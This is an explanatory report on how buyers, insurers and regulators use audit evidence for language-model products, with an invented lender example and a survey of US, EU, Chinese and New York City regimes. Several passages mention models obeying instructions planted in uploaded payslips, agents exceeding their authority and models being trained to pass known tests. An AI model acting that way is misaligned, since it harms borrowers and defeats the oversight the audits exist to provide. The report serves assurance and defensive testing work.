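| Document | Who examined what | Did anyone test outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer examined its own model, sometimes with outside help | Yes, but usually without the buyer's prompt, documents and tools |
| Third-party evaluation report | An outside evaluator examined a model, or one kind of risk in it | Usually, within the agreed access and time |
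| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body examined how a company manages its AI work | Not as a condition of the certificate |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm examined a service's controls, such as who can open customer data | No |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An auditor examined an AI agent's controls, and the scheme's owner tested the agent | Yes, for the agent that the vendor put forward |

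ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The auditor first reviews the documents and design of the management system, then checks how it works in practice, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, was published in 2025, according to Nemko Digital's *Our New Year AI Trust Special*. It sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, which gives buyers more reason to trust the certifier. The certificate still covers only management, so a certified company can sell a model that misreads fee schedules.

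A SOC 2 report may cover less than its reader assumes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to check whether such reports cover the places where the provider trains and runs its models, and whether an independent party verified earlier fixes. The lender should check both, because the vendor's report might cover its customer database but not the servers that generate replies to borrowers.

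AIUC-1 comes closer to an audit of a product. The start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 for AI agents. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that AIUC has accredited, the auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, while AIUC runs thousands of adversarial prompts. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports about 5,000 tests per agent. AI runs and analyses them, and people make the final check.

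The scheme's independence is harder to judge. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AIUC's own team helps companies close gaps before it tests them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused insured losses. That gives AIUC a reason to test carefully for those losses, but less reason to look for harms that no policy covers.

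### How buyers misread the documents

Buyers can mistake a certificate for a test result. If the vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the lender's marketing team might want to print "independently certified AI" beside the chat box. A borrower would reasonably assume that somebody had checked the answers. The lender should ask for the report behind each certificate and look for the number of tests, the failures and the pass marks. If the report has none of these, the certificate isn't evidence about the model's outputs.

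Clients can also read too much into a tester's accreditation. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that the cybersecurity body CREST now accredits firms that test AI systems, because buyers had no recognised way to judge whether a tester was competent. Singapore announced a similar programme in May. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers that accreditation doesn't guarantee a safe system, and that the assessments don't cover later changes or risks from connecting to other companies' systems.

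Clients can easily miss that a report covers an old version of a model, because the product name often stays the same. If the evaluator tested the vendor's March model and the lender is buying the October one, the lender can use the report to decide what to test, but not as evidence that the October model passes. AIUC-1 certificates reflect an annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly retest.

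The mistake clients are most tempted to make is to treat an audit of a model, or of another company's product, as an audit of their own product. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the vendor choose which one to certify. In the invented example, the vendor certified its own customer-service agent, which uses the same model as the lender's assistant but has different instructions and can't open credit files.

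### What the lender can take from the vendor

The vendor's evidence still saves the lender work. If the system card and the outside report both show that this version rarely helps with weapons or malware, the lender doesn't need to repeat those tests in full. If they show that the model often obeys instructions planted in documents, the lender can reject it before paying for an audit, because applicants will upload payslips that could contain such instructions. The documents also help the auditor choose tests. If the system card reports weaker results in long conversations, the auditor has a reason to write more long test conversations about arrears.

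The vendor can't settle anything that depends on what the lender added: the fee answers, the limits on the credit-file tool, the postcode's effect on draft notes, or the handover to staff. Buyers can now pay for tests of a finished application, including one that the British Standards Institution launched in October 2026 for chatbots, summarisers and retrieval systems. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, the test can measure correctness, consistency with the facts and toxicity, and it covers the customer's own data, prompts and filters. The lender's auditor has already done most of this testing, with questions written for the lender's borrowers.

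### What Singapore learned from testing applications

Singapore has run the largest public exercise of this kind. In early 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, paired 17 organisations that had language-model applications with 16 specialist testers. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes the results. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and several banking tools. Sixteen of the 17 were already live, seven of them only in a beta version or with a limited group of users, so the pilot is better evidence about testing applications in general than about testing them before release.

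Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by breaches of their industry's rules and harmful content. Only five of the 17 applications went through standard benchmarks. Testers simulated unusual situations for ten, wrote application-specific test sets for nine, and tried to make seven fail. PwC tested an assistant that drafts emails to wealthy clients of the bank Standard Chartered. It measured how often the drafts contained invented information or contradicted the facts, and how much they varied when the inputs stayed the same.

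The most common challenge was finding or writing realistic test data, which 13 of the 17 named. Five had trouble with the speed or availability of the connection to the system, five with confidentiality, and four with seeing what happened inside the application. Many pairs needed a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most ran a few hundred test cases. A lender could manage that amount of work, but the earlier calculations show that a few hundred cases can establish little about rare failures.

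Some of the report's own advice is too optimistic on this point. In a guest column, one of the testers writes that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure that happens 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing it even once is

$$1-0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000 prompts. A client should ask a tester to show this sum before accepting the claim.

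In the hospital's case, the tester first compared the application's final recommendations with an expert's. The tester then checked separately whether the model had extracted the right facts from the patient's reports, and used an ordinary script to run those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree. These separate checks can show which step went wrong. The lender's auditor similarly checked whether the retrieval step had supplied the right passage.

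The successor programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports that the programme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. That total may include the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest group had 13. One of the 13 was an internal chatbot at the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

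Neither programme can show how well the applications performed. The pilot's organisers did not ask to see the results, and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) promises participants that results will stay confidential. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found serious faults or whether the deployers fixed them.

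### Closing the remaining gaps by contract

The lender wants to use the assistant for two years, but the audit findings lapse when the model changes. The lender therefore asks for contract terms that let it find out about changes and respond to them.

The first term requires the vendor to give 30 days' notice of any change to the model and to keep the old version available for 60 days afterwards, so that the auditor can run both on the same questions. For urgent security fixes, the vendor gives notice on the same day. Without this term, the lender might first learn of a new version from borrowers' complaints.

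The contract also has to permit retests. A vendor's standard terms may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, but an attack test consists of such attempts. If the vendor enforced those terms, it could suspend the account that serves borrowers. The lender's contract names the auditor, allows attack tests on a separate account and lets the auditor repeat them after every change.

The lender can log its own prompts, retrieved passages and answers. The vendor agrees to label every answer with a fixed version name and the model's settings. The lender keeps the records for as long as a borrower could bring a complaint, and restricts who can read them because they contain people's financial information.

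The vendor must report incidents within two working days, including incidents at other clients that could affect the lender. Without this requirement, the lender would have no way of knowing if another lender found that a phrase in a payslip changes the model's recommendation.

Liability is the hardest term to negotiate. Suppose the vendor's standard contract limits its liability to one year's fees, £120,000. An unannounced update raises the error rate from 0.8% to 4%, and nobody notices for two months. That adds 12,800 wrong answers, and at £15 each to trace and correct, the bill is £192,000 before any compensation. The lender also has to prove that the model was at fault. Seven of the 12 errors in the first test came from the lender's own outdated fee schedule, and no vendor would pay for those. The liability clause divides costs between the two companies but doesn't take away a borrower's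 claim against the lender.

A small lender may get few of these terms from a large vendor. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the version changes only when the lender changes it. The lender would then not need notice of changes, but it would have to run the servers, and the best open-weight model it could get might make more mistakes than the vendor's.

### Banks, refused applicants, insurers and public buyers

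Banks already handle evidence of this kind through model risk management. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The regulator expects these banks to make sure that a vendor's model has been validated as strictly as their own, to check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit their purpose, and to monitor the results in use. People independent of the model's developers do the validation and can use an outside audit as evidence, but the bank's board remains responsible.

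A bank that uses a closed language model can monitor it but may have little information about the vendor's data. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published more specific test criteria for AI in finance. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* reports almost 100 of them in ten areas, including fairness, robustness and traceability. A lender outside Germany could use them as a checklist when deciding what its audit should cover.

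An applicant who is refused credit needs reasons specific to her own case. In the United States, Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Telling her only that she failed to achieve a qualifying score is not enough. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. In February 2025 it added that giving the applicant a complex formula doesn't count as an explanation.

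The invented lender has paired tests and Shapley values that show how the fall in income and the postcode affected the assistant's note. But a loan officer made the decision and may have had other reasons. Officers should record their reasons when they decide, and the lender should compare them with the test results. If officers keep writing "income" on files where the postcode also changed the note, the lender may be leaving a principal reason out of its letters. It needs to repair the assistant, because rewording the letter wouldn't remove the postcode's influence.

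Insurers want to know how often the system fails, how much each failure costs and how many failures could happen at once. The insurer Cowbell has announced a policy, available from January 2027, for small and medium-sized US businesses that use AI agents. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the policy covers agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, expose data or produce inaccurate output. An underwriter therefore has good reason to ask what the lender's assistant can do without a person's approval, whose files it can open and how quickly somebody can switch it off.

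The audit helps an insurer set the price of cover. Suppose one wrong answer in ten costs a borrower £40, which the lender repays. At an error rate of 0.8%, these repayments would cost the lender £6,400 a month, and at the upper bound of 1.6% they would cost £12,800. The insurer can base its premium on that range. It will have more trouble pricing the risk of a fault in the vendor's model that affects every lender using it in the same week, because one insurer may have sold policies to many of them.

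Public buyers often start with documents. In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to ask sellers of language models for an acceptable-use policy, model or system cards, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Germany's security office has also written criteria for AI in federal administration, according to usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* (2025). The US list gives agencies a common minimum, but an agency whose chatbot answers questions about benefits still has to test it on those questions. In the Singapore pilot, for example, one chatbot served government and utility clients in Malaysia, so the tester wrote attacks around Malaysian religious, racial and cultural sensitivities.

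### Whether buyers and insurers will create the demand

Miles Brundage, founder of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, thinks audits could spread without a law requiring them. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), he suggests that large companies could demand audits before buying models, insurers could require them before selling policies, and investors could insist on them to avoid unknown risks. The institute's funders include AIUC, which would profit if audits spread this way.

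There is some evidence for his view. Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, went through an AIUC-1 audit although no law requires one. AIUC has raised about €47 million, so investors at least expect demand. In research that the British Standards Institution cites, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. But the institution sells such validation, and leaders who say an audit would increase their trust may not pay for one.

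Insurers can exclude AI risks instead of requiring audits. National Law Review reports "absolute" AI exclusions in some policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of other people's money. A company with such an exclusion might pay for an audit to get separate cover, or go without cover for AI risks.

Singapore's experience suggests that demand for testing is still weak, or at least that buyers and testers have trouble finding each other. A public body had to bring many of the pairs together, was working towards paying part of the testers' fees, and plans to accredit testers for free. This may change because the market is young.

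Even a strong market would probably favour some tests over others. A buyer loses money when an agent leaks data or sends a payment to the wrong account, so it has reason to pay for tests of those failures. It has less reason to pay for tests of harms that fall mainly on applicants. Cowbell's policy may cover claims of algorithmic discrimination, so one insurer may have a reason to care about those harms. But that reason depends on applicants being able to bring claims, and one who never learns that her postcode affected the note is unlikely to do so.

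## How regulators use audit evidence

An applicant who is refused a loan because of her postcode can't rely on buyers or insurers to pay for a test that would reveal the reason. Legislators can require such a test, and regulators can run one themselves. But most of the new laws on AI audits concern the developers of the largest models and the risk of catastrophe, so they would not help her.

The laws also give audits very different effects. An audit can be a yearly duty, a condition of launching a service or evidence in a lawsuit, and sometimes it is only a promise. This was the position in December 2026:

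| Regime | Who must act | Subject of the examination | Examiner | Timing | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the largest models, with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law, including the duty to follow a safety framework | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | Fines for skipping the audit; the developer publishes the report |
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Auditors | The auditor's independence and competence | A state agency | Registry due in 2027; ban on unregistered auditors from 2029 | No duty to have an audit; an audit is relevant in a lawsuit |
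| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Their developers | The model and the developer's compliance | The European Commission or its experts | On the Commission's decision, since August 2026 | Fines, restrictions or recall |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Their providers | Compliance with the Act's requirements | Usually the provider itself | Before sale or use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Condition of entering the EU market |
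| US, Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers may volunteer | Frontier models | The federal government | Before release | No duty to take part |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | The working of their safety controls | An internal team and an outside auditor | During training and deployment | None; the Accord is voluntary |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Providers of public generative AI services | Training data, answers and refusals | The provider or an assessor it hires | Before registration of the service | Officials can refuse registration |
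| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | An independent auditor | In the year before use | Fines for having no audit, but no duty to drop a biased tool |

### Auditing the developer in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law requires audits of companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model. Each company must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. A model that gave thousands of borrowers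 slightly worse loan notes would fall outside this definition.

From 2028, the developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has met these duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the developer decides what to promise on each. If a developer promised to have two outside laboratories test every model's ability to help with biological weapons, and then used only one, the auditor would have to report a deviation. A developer that promised only to consider outside testing could get a clean report after considering it and deciding against it. The audit could therefore give developers a reason to promise less.

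The yearly audit doesn't have to come before a release, so a company that launches a model every two months could launch six between audits. Before or at each launch, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, but the law sets no minimum for their involvement.

The auditor gets better access than in many voluntary arrangements. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. In the report, the auditor must explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls and describe the information behind the conclusions. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions.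 State officials also get a redacted copy, and the law doesn't clearly entitle them to the full one.

A bad report doesn't stop a launch, and the developer has no duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state's attorney general could use the report as evidence for a penalty. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is only 0.2% of yearly revenue.

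**Who may do the audit.** An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. James and Chase Malackowski object in The Korea Times that Illinois has no licence, registry or disciplinary board for these auditors. They argue that the large accounting firms know how to check compliance but still have to build expertise in frontier models into their methods, while specialist evaluators understand models but don't normally do compliance audits. They run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from a formal profession, but they describe the gap in the law accurately.

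They also believe that many evaluators' research relationships with developers would disqualify them. That is less certain, because the law forbids a financial interest between auditor and developer but doesn't mention research relationships. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer but depends on it for access might still qualify.

### Regulating auditors in California

California started by regulating auditors. Its governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer or a lender to have an audit.

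The first law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A test of whether a loan assistant misquotes fees would probably not be covered unless state law required the lender to have controls against such errors. Auditors must also follow independence rules, which became weaker before the law passed: an earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars this only during the audit.

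A registered auditor must report anything in the audit's scope that nobody assessed and any serious gaps in evidence or access. The auditor gives the report to the audited company, but the law doesn't require the company to publish it. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose their registration after written notice and a chance to correct the problem.

The second law concerns "independent verification organizations", a voluntary higher tier of auditors that the state designates for their expertise in assessing AI risks. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legislature reduced the legal benefit of an audit as it revised the bill. An early version gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if one of these organisations had certified its model. A later draft replaced this defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care,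 which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law provides only that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Under the first draft, a certificate might have defeated a borrower's claim over a wrong fee even if the test behind it had never covered fees. Under the final law, the court can look at what the auditor tested. A legal summary on Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear and suggests that courts may count an audit in the company's favour. An audit could also hurt the company. If the auditor found the fault in March and the company didn't fix it until June, the report would help the borrower show that the company knew about it.

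On 18 September, an executive order moved up several deadlines. The state must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and open the registry that year (Mondaq gives both May and December as the opening month). The order also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws.

Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. It recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that developers have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.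 CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

These proposals would close the main gaps in the Illinois law, because developers would no longer write their own criteria or decide what regulators see. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would stand until a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask for a temporary injunction.

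None of this is law. The legislature was due back on 7 December. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, which campaigns for the plan, reports that the incoming governor has promised to follow through on it. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and she expects other states to introduce their own rules.

### When officials examine the model

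Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the European Union AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks. It can evaluate such a model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

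The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. These powers are much stronger than those in Illinois, but the Commission has to decide to use them, and developers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

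Developers commit to outside testing before release mainly through the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risks. A developer can skip this testing if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the full process. The developer can also go without outside testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

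The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators. But the developer runs the search, so it could offer a short test period or poor access and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The Commission would notice only if it read the terms of the call for evaluators.

The AI Act's rules on high-risk uses are the closest to the lender's case, since they cover systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. If the invented lender served borrowers in the EU, the assistant's "refer" notes would probably fall under these rules, but its answers about fees on their own probably wouldn't. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for this group of uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

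Even then, the lender wouldn't need an outside auditor. Providers of credit, recruitment and education systems check their own compliance and declare that they meet the requirements. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the recognised standards. AI in a product goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves a notified body. The lender could use its independent audit as evidence in its own assessment, and a financial supervisor could later ask to see it. But the lender could also leave out the paired tests on postcodes, and nobody outside the company would necessarily know before launch.

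In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system in which the US federal government examines frontier models before their release. The government hasn't published its criteria or even a list of subjects, so a client who hears that it has reviewed a model can't tell what officials looked for, or whether they found a serious fault and the developer released the model anyway. There is a case for keeping detailed tests for hacking or weapons secret, because they could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass them.

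The White House Accord of 29 September depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor that assesses it, and a board committee that receives the reports. The structure is sensible, but the Accord is one page long and says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The companies will also meet to set standards, so they will help write the criteria for their own audits.

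### China's numerical tests

China has gone furthest in quantifying a legal test. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, sets out what to test. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it when deciding on registrations.

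The provider builds three banks of questions and tests the service on random samples from them.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does the service refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

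The last two tests are paired, like the lender's two criteria, so that a service can't pass by refusing everything. The standard also requires providers to keep the question banks up to date and recommends refreshing them at least once a month.

The pass marks are less strict than they look because they apply to the observed result and make no allowance for chance. A service that truly gives acceptable answers 89% of the time would still reach 900 out of 1,000 about one time in six. If the standard followed the lender's rule and required the whole 95% interval to be above 90%, a service would need 919 acceptable answers.

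The average can also hide a complete failure on one kind of risk. The standard lists 31 kinds, and some need only 50 questions in the bank. In a bank of 2,000, a service could fail every question on three of these and lose only 7.5 percentage points, so it could still pass if it did well on everything else. The provider also writes the questions, so it could make them easy, and it may do the assessment itself.

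An acceptable answer in this test isn't always safe or accurate, because the test covers political risks, such as content that undermines state power or national unity, as well as familiar ones, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. A foreign buyer could therefore learn little from the overall pass rate. Still, this is the only regime in the table that combines numerical pass marks with a check before launch, and it shows that a legislature doesn't have to let the company set the pass marks.

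### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, which gives it a longer record than the newer laws. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent bias audit within the past year and must publish a summary. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

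If a tool selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, the women's impact ratio is $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Under an old rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't set this or any other minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

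The ratio is easy to calculate and compare, but it doesn't account for sample size. With 100 men and 100 women, the gap of 10 percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance could explain it. With 1,000 of each, the margin is about 4 points. The ratio also changes if it is calculated from rejections instead of selections. The same tool rejects 60% of the men and 70% of the women, which gives a ratio of 0.86 rather than 0.75.

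The ratio doesn't account for real differences between the groups, such as experience, so neither a low figure nor a high one shows whether the tool treats similar people differently. In the invented lender's paired test, changing only the applicant's name shifted the recommendations by 3.2 percentage points. If names were the only difference between two groups, and the assistant recommended "refer" for 40% of one and 36.8% of the other, the impact ratio would be 0.92, which wouldn't worry an auditor who calculated only the ratio.

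Few employers have published even this much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them, close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's count of around 20. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets each employer decide whether its own tool does. An employer with a bad ratio could conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions, and so publish nothing. Outsiders couldn't distinguish it from an employer with no tool.

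The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The responsible department relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

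Relying on complaints was likely to fail here because a rejected candidate rarely knows that a tool scored her, let alone that the employer should have published an audit of it.

### Minimal compliance and selective testing

Critics of compulsory audits can cite New York's Local Law 144 as evidence. When a law specifies a test, a company has reason to buy only that test. The audit required in New York covers sex and race or ethnicity, so an employer can comply without anyone checking whether the tool rejects older or disabled candidates. The employer can then describe the tool as independently audited, and a candidate may take this to mean that it passed, although the law sets no pass mark. HireVue's announcement about its own auditors, described earlier, shows that a company can present an inconclusive audit as favourable even without such a law. There is less direct evidence on how many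 people such statements mislead.

The case for legal duties starts from what companies can do without them. A vendor that commissions audits voluntarily can choose the subject, the auditor and which reports anyone sees. Suppose a faulty assistant has a 10% chance of passing any one audit by luck. If the vendor privately commissions five independent audits and publishes only the best, its chance of having a pass to show is

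$$1-0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

Clients would be misled even if every auditor in this example were honest and competent and the published report were accurate, because they wouldn't know about the other four reports. A client with enough bargaining power can demand to see every report, but a borrower can't. A rule that makes companies disclose all their audits protects both clients and borrowers.

A duty prevents selection only if the company can't avoid it through its own choices. In New York, the employer decides whether the law applies, and in Illinois, the developer writes much of the framework that the auditor will use. Under the EU's rules for credit systems, the provider will choose and grade most of the tests. New York's record is therefore strong evidence against duties that companies can define for themselves and that nobody inspects, but weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general,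 because the city barely enforced its audit requirement.

Stricter duties can also create problems. Officials may write the wrong tests, and a test set in statute is slow to change, while attacks and models change every month. If California licenses only a few organisations, developers may have to wait for them, and a mistake in one organisation's method would affect every model it examines. The state could reduce these problems by setting the subjects and pass marks in law and letting licensed auditors write and update the questions, which is roughly what the November report proposes.

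Developers should also have a duty to respond to published findings. The Belfer Center found no specific public response to most of the serious findings it studied, and an Illinois developer may reject its auditor's recommendations without giving reasons. A legislature could require the published replies and retests described earlier.

A law useful to the applicant whose postcode counted against her would require the lender to run paired tests on postcodes, give its supervisor the full results and stop using the notes if they failed. None of the regimes in the table requires all three. The EU's high-risk rules come closest, since they cover credit and require providers to look for biases in their data. But they don't apply until December 2027, and they will let the lender carry out its own assessment.
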